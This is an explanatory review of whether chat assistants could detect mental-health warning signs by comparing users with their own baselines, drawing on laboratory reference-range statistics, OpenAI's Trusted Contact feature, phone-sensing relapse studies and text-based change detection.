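Undiagnosed dementia probably explains many of the false alarms. Memory loss is typical of dementia, so a question about memory does little to distinguish it from delirium. According to their informants, 26 of the 35 patients flagged for delirium had also declined over the previous five years. The Sydney question asked about confusion and included the word "lately". It also required a yes or no, whereas the pilot accepted "a bit worse", which could describe almost any hospital patient. Some informants in the pilot replied by post, and nobody recorded how long they took, although delirium can come and go within a day.

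The pilot's question distinguished patients with delirium from those without about as well as the Sydney question did. In Sydney, informants flagged 44% of patients with delirium and 13% of those without, a difference of 31 percentage points. In the pilot, they flagged 77% and 44%, a difference of 33 points. The questions differed mainly in how much change informants needed to see before flagging a patient, which was less in the pilot. Both estimates are rough because there were only 27 cases of delirium in Sydney and 13 in the pilot.

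More specific questions may do better. In *A short delirium caregiver questionnaire for triage of elderly outpatients* (2021), Luijendijk, Quispel-Aggenbach and colleagues tested a telephone questionnaire on the caregivers of 234 people referred to a memory clinic in Rotterdam. It asks whether the patient's sleep has changed and whether they are sometimes as they were before the symptoms began. It also asks about hallucinations, suspicion, previous delirium and recent hospital stays. Sensitivity and specificity were both 73.5%, and the average wait for a first visit among patients with delirium fell from 32 days to 11. Ten patients with delirium went undetected because their caregivers reported neither a change in sleep nor any fluctuation, though clinicians later found one or both in six of them.

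These patients were mostly older and physically ill, so the percentages don't apply to chatbot users, but the point about wording probably does. An assistant could suggest that the bookkeeper ask his sister whether he has been talking faster this week, which is a better question than whether he seems all right. He would still have to relay her answer himself, and he might soften it or leave it out.

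An informant can also notice a change but have a sensible, mistaken explanation for it. Sophie Rottenberg's parents attributed her anxiety to job hunting. Her mother told NPR that by Thanksgiving 2024 Sophie's condition had worsened, and she used the word depression for the first time. Sophie died by suicide early the following February. Her family learned only months later how much she had confided in ChatGPT. Her parents could probably have confirmed that she had changed, but the chatbot had no access to what they knew.

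### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional feature that lets ChatGPT alert someone the user has chosen (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). An adult user nominates one other adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to contact them directly, and suggests ways to begin.

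A small team of trained people reviews the conversation before any notice goes out, and OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason, without chat details or transcripts, and asks them to check in. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the current help page, describes the trigger more narrowly as talk of suicide and stresses that the feature is not an emergency service.

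The arrangement respects the user's own account more than a silent inference would, since the user chooses the contact beforehand and is told first that the contact may be notified. But it doesn't gather information from the contact. The bookkeeper's sister could learn that he had discussed suicide, but she couldn't use the feature to tell ChatGPT that he had stopped sleeping. If he were manic and never mentioned suicide, the feature wouldn't alert her. She can use what she knows about his usual state only when she calls him.

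The feature also depends on people finding it before they need it. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), a reporter asked her editor and several other users, and none had seen a prompt about it. A colleague who then opened a new account saw no mention of it at sign-up. When the reporter asked the voice assistant about it, it replied that she might be thinking of another app, and it acknowledged the feature only after she corrected it. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice conversations and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it in text chats when a user seems suicidal and very distressed. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

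Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the setup simple but thought it might be harder for someone very upset. In her focus groups, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts and already attended peer support groups wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about such thoughts may be more reluctant to sign up, because people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others.

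## How many observations a personal baseline needs

The bookkeeper can tell an assistant in one line that he usually sleeps seven hours. If the assistant has to work out his habits from his messages, the number of messages it needs depends on the habit. Laboratory medicine has dealt with the same problem in blood tests. A laboratory normally prints each result beside a population norm, the range that contains the middle 95% of results from healthy people. A result can stay inside that range and still be a large change for the patient.

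*Prediction interval* (Coskun, 2024) gives an invented example in which a patient's blood sugar rises from 4.22 to 5.11 millimoles per litre from one day to the next. Both results are within the normal range of 3.88 to 5.55, so neither would worry a doctor who had just met the patient. But the patient's ten earlier results averaged 4.29 and varied very little, so the rise is unlikely to be ordinary fluctuation.

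### When a personal range beats the norm

The index of individuality helps a laboratory decide whether to compare patients with themselves:

index = CV_I / CV_G

CV_I and CV_G are the within-person and between-person coefficients of variation, which are standard deviations expressed as a percentage of the average. Some versions add the laboratory's measurement error to CV_I.

*Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* (Flatland, Baral and Freeman, 2020) gives the usual cut-offs for the ratio of within-person to between-person variation. Below 0.6, people have very different averages but each stays close to their own. A norm wide enough for everyone will miss large changes in any one person, so a personal range works better. Above 1.4, each person fluctuates so much that the norm works nearly as well. Vets now usually invert the ratio, so a high number in their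 papers means that individuals differ.

Blood sugar has a low index of 0.48, based on variation of 5.1% within people and 10.7% between them, which *Evaluation of Biological Variation of Different Clinical Laboratory Analytes* found in healthy adults in Bangladesh. *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype* reports ratios below 0.5 for most blood-count markers. One patient's white cell count mostly stayed between 4.5 and 8.1 for twenty years, while the hospital's normal range was 4.5 to 11.0. A count of 10 would have been unusual for that patient, but someone without the patient's history would have considered it normal.

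The hour at which people write to an assistant may also vary more between people than within one person, since the promoter and the bookkeeper keep very different hours and each is fairly regular. Irritability may be closer to the opposite, because most people are irritable on some days and not on others.

### How many results pin down an average

Flatland and colleagues also give a formula for the number of results needed to estimate a person's own average:

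*n* = (*Z* × √(CV_I² + CV_A²) / *D*)²

*Z* sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. CV_A is the measurement error, or how much results differ when a laboratory tests the same sample repeatedly. *D* is the acceptable error in the estimated average, usually 10%.

Wicker, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *Biological variation of baseline serum cortisol concentration in healthy dogs, part 2*, applied this formula to cortisol, a stress hormone, using weekly samples from 18 dogs. Within-dog variation was 32.4% and measurement error was 6.9%, which combine to 33.1%. Estimating a dog's baseline to within 10% would therefore take *n* = (1.96 × 33.1 / 10)², or about 42 samples, which they consider impractical for most patients. Accepting an error of 20% would cut the number to about 11, because the formula squares the ratio of variation to error.

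A baseline for blood sugar in people needs far fewer observations. According to Coskun, three or four results are enough if the laboratory takes the figure for within-person variation from studies of other people. In his example, four results average 4.21 and that variation is 5%, which gives a personal range of 3.75 to 4.67. The four results are close together, so a range based on their spread would run only from about 4.05 to 4.36, and many healthy results would fall outside it. Coskun therefore asks for at least five results before a laboratory estimates someone's variation from their own data, and the range needs a larger multiplier than 1.96 while the record is short.

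For an assistant, measurement error would include any inconsistency in how a language model scores a message, though this may be small. In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, a model scored 200 diary entries five times each, and its scores had an average repeatability of 0.987 out of 1. Consistent scores can still be wrong, but scoring the same message again would add little, so the assistant would need messages from more days.

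The sample-size formula gives the number of observations needed for an accurate average, but a shorter history can still be useful. For cortisol in dogs, the index is about 0.88 when calculated as within-dog variation divided by between-dog variation, which puts it between the two cut-offs. A vet with five earlier cortisol results has a poor estimate of a dog's average, but may still judge the next result better than a vet with none.

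### Blending the norm with a person's own record

A short record becomes useful sooner if the assistant combines it with the population average, μ. Before any observations, μ is the best guess at a person's average, and it is typically off by τ, the between-person standard deviation. After *n* observations, the person's own mean, *x̄*, is a second guess, typically off by σ/√*n*, where σ is the within-person standard deviation.

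The best way to combine two independent guesses is to weight each by one over its squared error. The population average then gets 1/τ² and the person's own mean gets *n*/σ². The share of the weight that goes to the person's own mean is

*w* = (*n*/σ²) / (*n*/σ² + 1/τ²) = *n*τ² / (*n*τ² + σ²),

and the blended estimate is μ + *w*(*x̄* − μ).

An alarm has to allow for the remaining doubt about the person's average and for the ordinary fluctuation of the next observation. A 95% alarm goes off when that observation differs from the blended estimate by more than

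1.96 × √(σ² + τ²σ² / (*n*τ² + σ²)).

If the person is in their usual state, about one observation in twenty will cross this line by chance.

Suppose the sign is the hour of someone's last message of the day, and people average 11 p.m. with τ = 2 hours and σ = 1.5 hours. The table compares this with a second sign for which τ is 0.5. All the figures are invented.

| Earlier observations | Weight on own mean, τ = 2 | Departure needed, τ = 2 | Weight on own mean, τ = 0.5 | Departure needed, τ = 0.5 |
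|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.9 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 3.8 | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 3.2 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.9 | 1 | 2.9 |

With no history, the assistant would raise an alarm only after 3:54 a.m., so a message at 2:50 a.m. would not trigger one, whoever sent it. One earlier evening for each user is enough to change that. If the bookkeeper stopped at 6 p.m. that evening, the assistant would expect him to stop at about 7:50 p.m. and would raise an alarm after about 11:30 p.m., so the 2:50 message would trigger one. If the promoter stopped at 3 a.m., the assistant would expect her to stop at about 1:35 a.m. and would raise an alarm only after about 5:20 a.m., so the same message from her would not trigger one.

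For the second sign, even an unlimited history lowers the threshold only from 3.1 to 2.9, because people differ so little on it that the norm already describes each of them well. A short history can therefore help greatly with one sign and hardly at all with another, even for the same user.

*A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals* (Røys, Viste and colleagues, 2025) tested the blend on nine blood measures in 30 healthy adults. An alarm set at 95% should flag about 5% of their results. For the protein albumin, the norm flagged 4.7% and the personal ranges flagged 0.3%. For the hormone cortisone, the norm flagged 7.1% and the personal ranges flagged 3.9%. The norm also tended to flag the same healthy people repeatedly because their averages were unusual, as it would with the promoter.

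The blend assumes that everyone fluctuates by the same amount, which can be badly wrong. When Røys and colleagues took their cortisol figures from a small study of volunteers, 16.4% of healthy men's results fell outside their personal ranges, about three times as many as intended. They suspect that some men's cortisol varies more than others'. Chat users probably differ at least as much, since some people keep strict hours and others don't.

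An assistant could use only the person's own record instead of borrowing, but it would have to wait longer. In *Adaptive reference ranges*, Roshan, Das and colleagues (2025) compared this own-record method with one that blends in borrowed data. The own-record method could not make judgments before the third measurement, and in simulations its false alarm rate became similar to the blend's only by about the thirtieth. They also compared the methods on an inflammation marker in Premier League footballers. For one player with eight abnormal values, the blend caught six and raised two false alarms, while the own-record method caught five and raised one.

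Anti-doping authorities already use both population data and an athlete's own earlier results to set the athlete's expected range, through the athlete biological passport described in *Ten years of collecting hematological athlete biological passport samples*. The starting range can come from people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, according to *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results*.

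An assistant could use its guess about a user's job to set a starting range in the same way, as long as it revises the estimate when evidence comes in. For the bartender who works lunches, τ is 1 hour and σ is 0.5 hours. After one night of going to bed at her usual 11 p.m., the weight on her own record is already 0.8, and the estimate moves from the bartenders' average of 3 a.m. to 11:48 p.m.

### How much a history could add for signs of mood

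The share of variation that comes from differences between people, τ²/(τ² + σ²), is also the weight that the blend gives to a single observation. An unlimited history would multiply the norm's alarm threshold by √(1 − share), so the share alone determines how far a history can lower that threshold.

No study gives the number of observations a baseline needs for warning signs in chats, but several give it for related measures. *Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity* and *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity* studied depressed patients who repeatedly recorded speech samples and rated their mood. *The bidirectional relationship between depression and perceived social support among college freshmen* used daily diaries. The last row comes from the Reddit posts that Harry and colleagues scored.

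| Measure | Share between people | Most a history could lower the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings, patients' ratings | 0.59 | 36% |
| Daily depression, students' ratings | 0.51 | 30% |
| Depression, patients' ratings | 0.47 | 27% |
| Feeling energetic, patients' ratings | 0.27 | 15% |
| Types of word in patients' speech | 0.14–0.32 | 7–18% |
| Traits scored from Reddit posts | 0.25–0.31 | 13–17% |

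A history would help more with people's ratings of their own low mood than with the words they use. This is inconvenient for an assistant that relies on stored chats, because it has the words but would have to ask for the ratings.

The figures for speech are probably too low for ordinary users. The patients were all depressed, so they differed less from one another than people in general do, and they were undergoing sleep deprivation therapy, which aims to change mood quickly. Their speech samples averaged only about 38 words, and measurements from text that short are noisy. Harry and colleagues deliberately chose posts from different forums, so a whole day's messages on familiar subjects might give a higher share.

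### Where chats break the assumptions

The formulas assume that observations are independent, but messages from the same evening are correlated. If each pair has a correlation of *r*, then *m* messages are equivalent to only *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* = 0.5, twenty messages are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and a thousand to about two. An assistant should therefore count days or weeks rather than messages.

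Observations may also be too close together. Flatland and colleagues cite studies of several blood measures in which the variation in a person's results increased with the gap between samples, up to four or five days, and then levelled off. A baseline built from three consecutive days would make someone look steadier than they are, and an ordinary change the following week could be flagged as unusual.

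A person's normal state also depends on their situation. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, draw on studies in which unpleasant events raised negative feelings by about half to one standard deviation, and weekends lowered them by around 0.4 standard deviations. One of their remedies is to calculate a separate average and spread for each of the four combinations of weekday or weekend, with or without an unpleasant event. This can leave few observations for some combinations. Their simulations had a baseline of 300 daily ratings, and if something unpleasant happens on one day in five, only about 17 of those days would be weekend days with an unpleasant event. Chats cover far more than four situations. If a user asks about tax in January and a funeral in February, the subject has changed, and the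 assistant may have no earlier conversation about grief for comparison.

People also choose when to write. If someone opens the app only on bad nights, their baseline will reflect only those nights, and more conversations will make the average more precise without correcting the bias. Hospital records have a similar problem because doctors often order a test only once they suspect an illness. Gaps in use are just as hard to interpret. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed the full chat histories of 36 American students and found that use fell during spring break, the summer and the December holidays. A monitor that treated a drop in messages as a sign of withdrawal would have wrongly flagged students who were on holiday.

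A shared account can hide a change. Suppose the bookkeeper writes at about 6 p.m. and his teenage son at about 1 a.m., each with a standard deviation of 1.5 hours. If each sends half the messages, the account averages 9:30 p.m. with a standard deviation of 3.8 hours. Even after a long history, only a message nearly seven and a half hours from the average, at about 5 a.m., would trigger an alarm, so the bookkeeper's message at 2:50 a.m. would go unflagged.

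Finally, people's usual state changes for ordinary reasons, such as a new baby or a different shift. Their general chat habits, however, seem fairly stable. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months. The complexity of a user's messages rose by only 6% to 10% as they gained experience, while differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. They also cite research on public chats that concluded that how people express themselves takes shape within their first three to five conversations.

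The norm across users changed faster than individual users did. Message complexity across Copilot rose about one and a half times in six months, mainly because new users wrote differently from earlier ones. A company that calculated its norm once and never updated it would soon be comparing people with a norm that no longer described its users.

A stable habit can still be unhealthy, and none of these formulas can correct a history gathered during illness. In *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, each 28-day baseline started only when clinicians' ratings showed no current episode, a check an assistant cannot make.

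### The numbers nobody has published

No published study appears to give τ and σ for any warning sign in people's chats with an assistant, even one as simple as the hour at which they write. Published studies also don't seem to report how strongly messages from the same evening correlate, how much more some users vary than others, how quickly a user's normal state changes, or what share of accounts have more than one user. Without these figures, a designer can't tell whether a baseline needs four conversations or forty.

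The nearest studies measure other things. Hicke and Tomlinson report averages for large groups of users and cover topics, tasks and message complexity, not signs of illness. *Tailored to you* (2026) measures how close people felt to a chatbot and how much they said they disclosed, and it separates differences between people from changes across repeated sessions. *LongCounsel-8* (2026) tracks the severity of depression across counselling sessions. None of the five methods it tested estimated change better than guessing that nothing had changed, and giving the methods earlier sessions could make real improvement look smaller.

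Public chat collections can't easily fill this gap. The filtered WildChat collection that Hicke and Tomlinson used had 2.52 million conversations from 1.83 million internet addresses, so at least six in ten addresses had only one conversation. An address also doesn't reliably identify one person, because a household may share one and a traveller may use several. Records that cover months and include a crisis are even harder to obtain, as Min and colleagues point out, and collecting them can put vulnerable people at risk. The companies that run assistants could calculate τ and σ for the times and lengths of messages without reading what anyone wrote.

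## Whether comparing people with themselves detects more

Nobody has published the figures needed to set a baseline from chats, but researchers have tried personal baselines with phone data. They followed people with schizophrenia for months, worked out what was usual for each person, and looked for departures from it before a relapse.

Such studies can show that behaviour changes before an illness returns. That alone doesn't show that a personal baseline detects more than a norm, because some changes are large enough for a stranger to notice. A direct test would compare the same measurements with both the person's own record and the range for people in general. Concussion clinics can do this when an athlete took a cognitive test before the season and takes it again after a blow to the head. The psychiatric studies closest to this test also changed other things.

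### How a phone learns what is usual

The simplest method scores each day against the person's own record. If someone spends *m* hours a day at home on average, with a standard deviation of *s*, a day with *x* hours at home scores (*x* − *m*)/*s*. A score far from zero counts as an anomaly. Phones record dozens of such measures, so a system can also look for unusual combinations of them.

Some newer systems use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a day's measurements into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. It learns from what the review *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* calls "days of relative health", and it rebuilds a day unlike those badly. One common measure of the error is

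*e* = (1/*k*) × Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²,

where *k* is the number of measurements, *x*ᵢ are the real values and *x̂*ᵢ the rebuilt ones. When *e* passes a threshold, the system counts an anomaly. It can learn without any examples of relapse, which is useful because relapses are rare, but somebody has to say which days were healthy.

*Predicting Early Warning Signs of Psychotic Relapse From Passive Sensing Data* (Adler, Ben-Zeev and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to phone records from 60 people and found 108% more anomalies in the 30 days before a relapse than in stable periods. *Biomarkers for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* (Ricci, Sarni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found a median specificity of 88% but a sensitivity of only 25%.

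A warning sign can become twice as common before a relapse and still be absent on most days. If someone has 12 odd days in 100 when well and 25 in 100 before a relapse, three-quarters of the days before the relapse still look ordinary.

### The 89% result

Henson, D'Mello and colleagues (2021) reported a much higher figure from Boston in *Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia*. They analysed an average of about four months of data from 63 people with schizophrenia and three months from 27 healthy people. Phones recorded the participants' location, movement, calls, texts and screen use, and the participants also answered surveys and did a short attention task. The researchers sorted the measures into six groups, such as mobility, sociability and sleep, and looked for days when two groups of measures were both unusual for a participant.

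These paired anomalies identified people who relapsed with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 75%. Of the people flagged, 60% had relapsed.

But 11 of the 27 healthy participants (41%) had at least one paired anomaly, almost the same share as among the patients (28 of 63, or 44%). Henson and colleagues suggest that many of the healthy participants were students with irregular schedules. A day that is unusual for someone may have an ordinary cause, such as an exam the next day.

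Among the patients alone, the method did better than the main figures imply. The paper's counts suggest about 24 of the 28 flagged patients relapsed, and only about four of the 36 who stayed well were flagged.

A live system would probably not do so well, because it would have only the data collected so far. The researchers calculated each baseline from the same months in which they searched for anomalies, so days after a relapse helped to define what had been unusual before it. Some relapses had no exact date, so it is hard to say how much warning an anomaly gave. Nobody in the study went into hospital, and in most relapses a clinician had increased the patient's care or noted much worse symptoms.

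Henson and colleagues predicted that personal combinations of signs would do better than a population model. They report no results for a population model, so their study leaves that prediction untested.

### A larger study in three cities

Some of the same researchers then tried the approach in Boston, Bangalore and Bhopal. In *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19*, Cohen, Naslund and colleagues (2023) followed 76 people with schizophrenia and 56 healthy people for an average of about five months. Twenty of the patients relapsed. After collecting the data, the researchers ran software that compared each measurement with others from the same person at around the same time.

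Anomalies were 2.12 times as frequent in the month before a relapse as at other times, close to the doubling that Adler and colleagues found. But only 13 of the 188 anomalies (6.9%) fell in such a month. The paper's sensitivity of 0.6% isn't directly comparable with the Boston study's 89%, because the Boston study counted people, while this one counted single measurements, nearly all of which look normal even in the month before a relapse.

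Cohen and colleagues also compared their method with a simpler model trained on pooled data from all patients, including demographic details and patients' reports of their symptoms and medication. This model predicted relapse 1.5 times as often in months with a relapse as in other months, so they conclude that anomaly detection was 1.41 times as effective (2.12 divided by 1.5).

That conclusion depends on a single correct prediction. Only one of the simpler model's 15 alarms was correct. If it had detected one more of the 21 relapse months, its ratio would have been about 3 instead of 1.5, higher than the anomaly method's. The two methods had almost the same share of correct alarms, 6.7% for the simpler model and 6.9% for the anomaly method. The anomaly method also used phone sensor data that the simpler model lacked, so even a clear win would not have shown that the personal baseline was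 responsible.

### Personal models and pooled models

*Relapse prediction using wearable data through convolutional autoencoders and clustering* (Yan, Speed and Taylor, 2025) offers a closer comparison, using smartwatch records collected from ten patients with psychotic disorders over two and a half years. Clinicians had labelled 560 of the 2,699 days as relapse. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each patient on days without relapse.

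Their best version had an AUROC of 0.633, meaning it would rank a relapse day above an ordinary one about 63% of the time. An earlier model that the project's own team trained on all the patients together had a median AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

The improvement may come as much from using sleep data as from using personal models. Yan and colleagues tried eight set-ups, and the best used only data recorded while patients slept. When they trained the personal models on data from the whole day, the AUROC was 0.496 or 0.527, no better than the pooled model's.

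But the patients' signs of relapse differed. One patient's sleeping heart rate rose from about 79 to 88 beats a minute during relapse. Another moved more during sleep, a change that did not distinguish the first patient's relapses. A pooled model built to find one shared pattern could easily miss both changes.

Counting favourable studies makes the field look more settled than it is. *Digital phenotyping and digital monitoring technologies for relapse detection in mental health* (Dormechele, Addo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with about 12,000 participants and classed 17 as positive. Many of these tested treatment apps, or whether people would keep using the technology, and a study could count as positive for improving engagement. Only five evaluated predictive algorithms or tools for sorting patients by need, and three of those had positive results. The review also lists several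 studies as both positive and mixed. The reviewers did not calculate an overall accuracy because the studies defined and measured relapse too differently.

Ricci and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether sensor data add anything to regular questions about symptoms on the same phone, which matters for the view that assistants should ask. *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis*, another 2026 review, warns against treating this kind of monitoring as a validated early-warning system. *Using Passive Sensing to Predict Psychosis Relapse* describes a larger planned test, the CONNECT study. Its researchers will combine questionnaires with phone and wearable data and send alerts to patients or their clinicians.

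### Changes in what people write

An assistant sees writing, which may be weaker evidence than sensor data. Henson and colleagues cite a 2019 study that looked for anomalies in social media posts by people with schizophrenia. The method predicted relapse over a month with a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 38%, which means it also flagged 62% of the cases without a relapse.

Computer scientists have studied change in writing more directly through CLPsych, a workshop on language and clinical psychology that runs competitions for research teams. In 2022, teams had to find "moments of change" in a user's posts. The 2025 competition added harder tasks, such as finding the passages that support a judgement and writing summaries. In 2026, teams had to identify helpful and harmful states of mind in each post, find the moments of change and summarise how the person's state developed.

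A moment of change can be a switch, which is a sudden change in well-being, or an escalation, in which a mood gradually intensifies. It would be a switch if the bookkeeper posted cheerfully on Monday and in despair on Tuesday, and an escalation if his posts became a little bleaker each day for a week.

*CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came fourth in finding moments of change. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real changes found, was 0.572 out of 1. The organisers' strongest comparison model scored the same, and a small language model given no examples scored 0.272.

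The system found 71% of switches, but only 33% of the posts it flagged as switches really were. It found 83% of escalations, and 62.5% of its escalation flags were correct. The test included only ten people, so these figures could be quite different in another group.

The team's experiments give some support to comparing people with themselves. Their classifiers read each post together with neighbouring posts, and scored higher on practice data as the number of neighbours increased from zero to three. But this compares people only with their last few posts, which may all come from the same bad fortnight. The final escalation model also read posts written after the one it was judging, which an assistant wouldn't have when it replies.

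### Before and after a bipolar diagnosis

Longer histories show that people's language does change around an illness. *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media* (Plank and Zlomuzica, 2025) studied 9,164 Reddit users who said they had bipolar disorder, 6,173 who said they had depression and 45,117 others. A language model extracted the date of diagnosis from posts in which people mentioned it, and was right in 75% of cases. The researchers compared posts from 45 to 7 months before the diagnosis with posts from the month of the diagnosis and the six months after.

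Of 244 topics, 200 changed differently in the bipolar group than among the ordinary users. The largest increases were in talk of bipolar disorder itself, other psychiatric conditions and medication. These are poor warning signs, since someone who has just been diagnosed has a reason to discuss it. An assistant might be able to see other changes in a user with no diagnosis, such as writing less about cooking, shopping and cars, and more about astrology.

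Changes in style were small. Compared with ordinary users, the bipolar group's posts became longer by about a third of a standard deviation, and their use of personal pronouns rose by less than half that. Changes this small in one person would rarely trigger an alarm set at two standard deviations. They also did not differ significantly from the changes in the depression group, so they would not have helped distinguish the two conditions.

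After the diagnosis, talk of mood disorders followed a yearly cycle in both groups of patients but not among the ordinary users. The bipolar group talked about them more than ordinary users did in October and November. A baseline gathered over one summer would be a poor guide to November. A baseline covering several years could cause the opposite problem, since a system might learn that someone is low every winter and treat that as usual for them.

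Plank and Zlomuzica studied averages across groups and did not try to detect episodes in individuals.

### More history without a baseline

Another Reddit study seems at first to show that more can be detected with a longer record. Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit*, collected the histories of 6,337 people who posted in general forums on subjects such as films and travel. Of these, 766 (12.1%) later posted in a forum about a condition such as depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder. The researchers tried to predict who would do so from each person's earlier writing.

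The measure of success was the C-index, which is the probability that, of two users, the model gave the higher risk to the one who first posted in a mental health forum sooner. Guessing would score 0.5, as with AUROC.

| What the model used | C-index |
|---|---|
| Words in the 10 latest posts | 0.677 |
| Words in the earlier half of the history | 0.742 |
| Words in the full history | 0.763 |
| Words in the later half | 0.770 |
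| Words in the earlier and later halves, kept separate | 0.772 |
| Posts read in order by a neural network | 0.790 |
| Posting activity, without any words | 0.797 |
| Words in the full history and posting activity | 0.823 |

The rise from 0.677 to 0.763 does not show that persistent memory would help an assistant detect more by comparing people with themselves. The model that used the full history pooled all of a person's posts into one document and compared it with other people's documents. It did not estimate what was usual for each person or look for departures from it. More posts provided more information about what kind of person was writing, and some kinds of people are more likely to end up in these forums.

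The version that kept the two halves separate comes closer to comparing people with their own baseline. It could respond to change by giving a word a positive weight in the later half and a negative one in the earlier half. It scored 0.772, against 0.770 for the later half alone, and scores varied by about 0.015 between rounds of testing, so adding people's earlier writing to their recent writing made almost no difference.

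The neural network that read posts in order gives some evidence on the other side. It scored 0.790, compared with 0.758 for a model that averaged the same kind of language data, so the order of the posts seems to carry information. The network may have picked up gradual change, but it also differed from the averaging model in other ways.

Posting activity predicted the outcome better than the words people used, mostly because of how much people posted. Someone who posts constantly has more chances to come across a mental health forum, so the amount they post may reveal little about their health. Ahmed and colleagues also acknowledge that the outcome is only a stand-in for seeking help; a person might, for example, be asking on behalf of a brother.

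People who later turned to these forums posted at almost the same hours as people who did not. But the researchers used one standard clock for everyone, which could hide a difference in local bedtimes. In the Pennsylvania study of ChatGPT histories, people with more depressive symptoms had more of their conversations late at night.

### One earlier measurement

An assistant without a long record of someone might still have one good measurement from the past. In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model could use such a measurement to detect change. Students completed short questionnaires on depression and anxiety at least 50 days apart while their phones and wearables recorded their behaviour. The system received the first questionnaire and the behavioural data from the 14 days before each questionnaire, and had to judge whether the second score was better,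 worse or the same.

Four copies of GPT-5.4 each compared one behaviour across the two fortnights: sleep, physical activity, movement between places or phone use. Each copy received a summary of research on how that behaviour relates to depression or anxiety. A fifth copy combined the four comparisons, and a sixth estimated how the student would answer the questionnaire now.

For depression, the system was right 56% of the time on 124 pairs of questionnaires from one group of students, compared with 45% for always answering "the same". On 40 pairs from another group, it was right 52% of the time, compared with 40%. For anxiety, it was right 45% of the time in the first group and 48% in the second, while always answering "the same" would have been right 42% and 35% of the time.

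The methods that Ji and colleagues used for comparison may be more informative. They used the same first questionnaire and data from the same two fortnights, yet in the larger group most did no better on depression than always answering "the same". Four simpler ways of prompting the language model were right only 29% to 34% of the time. A baseline was not enough, because a model also had to identify which changes mattered.

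The experiment can't show how much the baseline contributed to the successes, since no version of the system was tested without data from the first fortnight. The first questionnaire could also help for a reason that has little to do with noticing change, because someone who scores zero can't improve and someone with a very high score has more room to. The depression scale runs only from 0 to 6, and a difference of one point counted as a change, so some of the changes were probably noise in how people answered.

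### From phones and posts to chats

Much of the evidence for personal baselines comes from signals that an assistant in a typed conversation doesn't receive. Of the 28 patients in the Boston study with paired anomalies, 21 had anomalies only in the data that the phone recorded in the background. Henson and colleagues suggest that the surveys produced fewer anomalies because phones collect more data than surveys do, and because people approaching a relapse may report their symptoms differently or lose insight into them. Both reasons apply to chats, which also depend on what a person decides to write.

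Missing data are harder to interpret in chats too. In the three-city study, the researchers obtained about 57% of the sensor data they hoped for and 29% of the survey data. They knew how much should have arrived each day, so they could treat a gap as a possible sign and include data quality in their model. An assistant has no schedule of expected messages to compare a silence with.

The patients in the phone studies also had a known illness, and researchers or clinicians checked whether they had relapsed. A general-purpose assistant would have to detect a first episode in someone with no diagnosis, and it might never find out whether it was right. Without that feedback, it is hard to choose a threshold or learn which signs matter for a particular person.

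Still, the idea is easier to test in chats than these differences might suggest. The Pennsylvania researchers collected people's ChatGPT histories but only one depression score per person. If people in a similar study completed the questionnaire monthly for a year, researchers could apply a population threshold and a personal one to the same messages, with both set to raise the same number of alarms. The better detector would be the threshold that caught more of the months in which people got worse. The comparison should include people whose histories begin during an illness, because a personal baseline is most likely to fail for them.

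## How often an alarm would be right

A personal threshold could catch more bad months than a population threshold and still be wrong most of the times it raised an alarm, because the conditions it looks for are rare. If *p* is the base rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the share of alarms that are right (the positive predictive value) is

*p* × *Se* / (*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)).

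Suppose, using invented figures, that one conversation in a thousand comes from someone at acute risk, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Among 100,000 conversations there are 100 real cases, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 conversations. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are right.

Catching every real case would raise the share of correct alarms only to about 9%. Raising the specificity to 99.8% would cut the false alarms to about 200, and about 31% of alarms would then be right. To achieve this, a personal baseline would have to remove four-fifths of the false alarms and still catch the same 90 people.

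In the Norwegian study of healthy adults' blood tests, personal ranges removed more than nine in ten of the false alarms that the norm produced for albumin, but fewer than half for cortisone. Nobody in the study was ill, so it couldn't show how many real changes the personal ranges would have missed.

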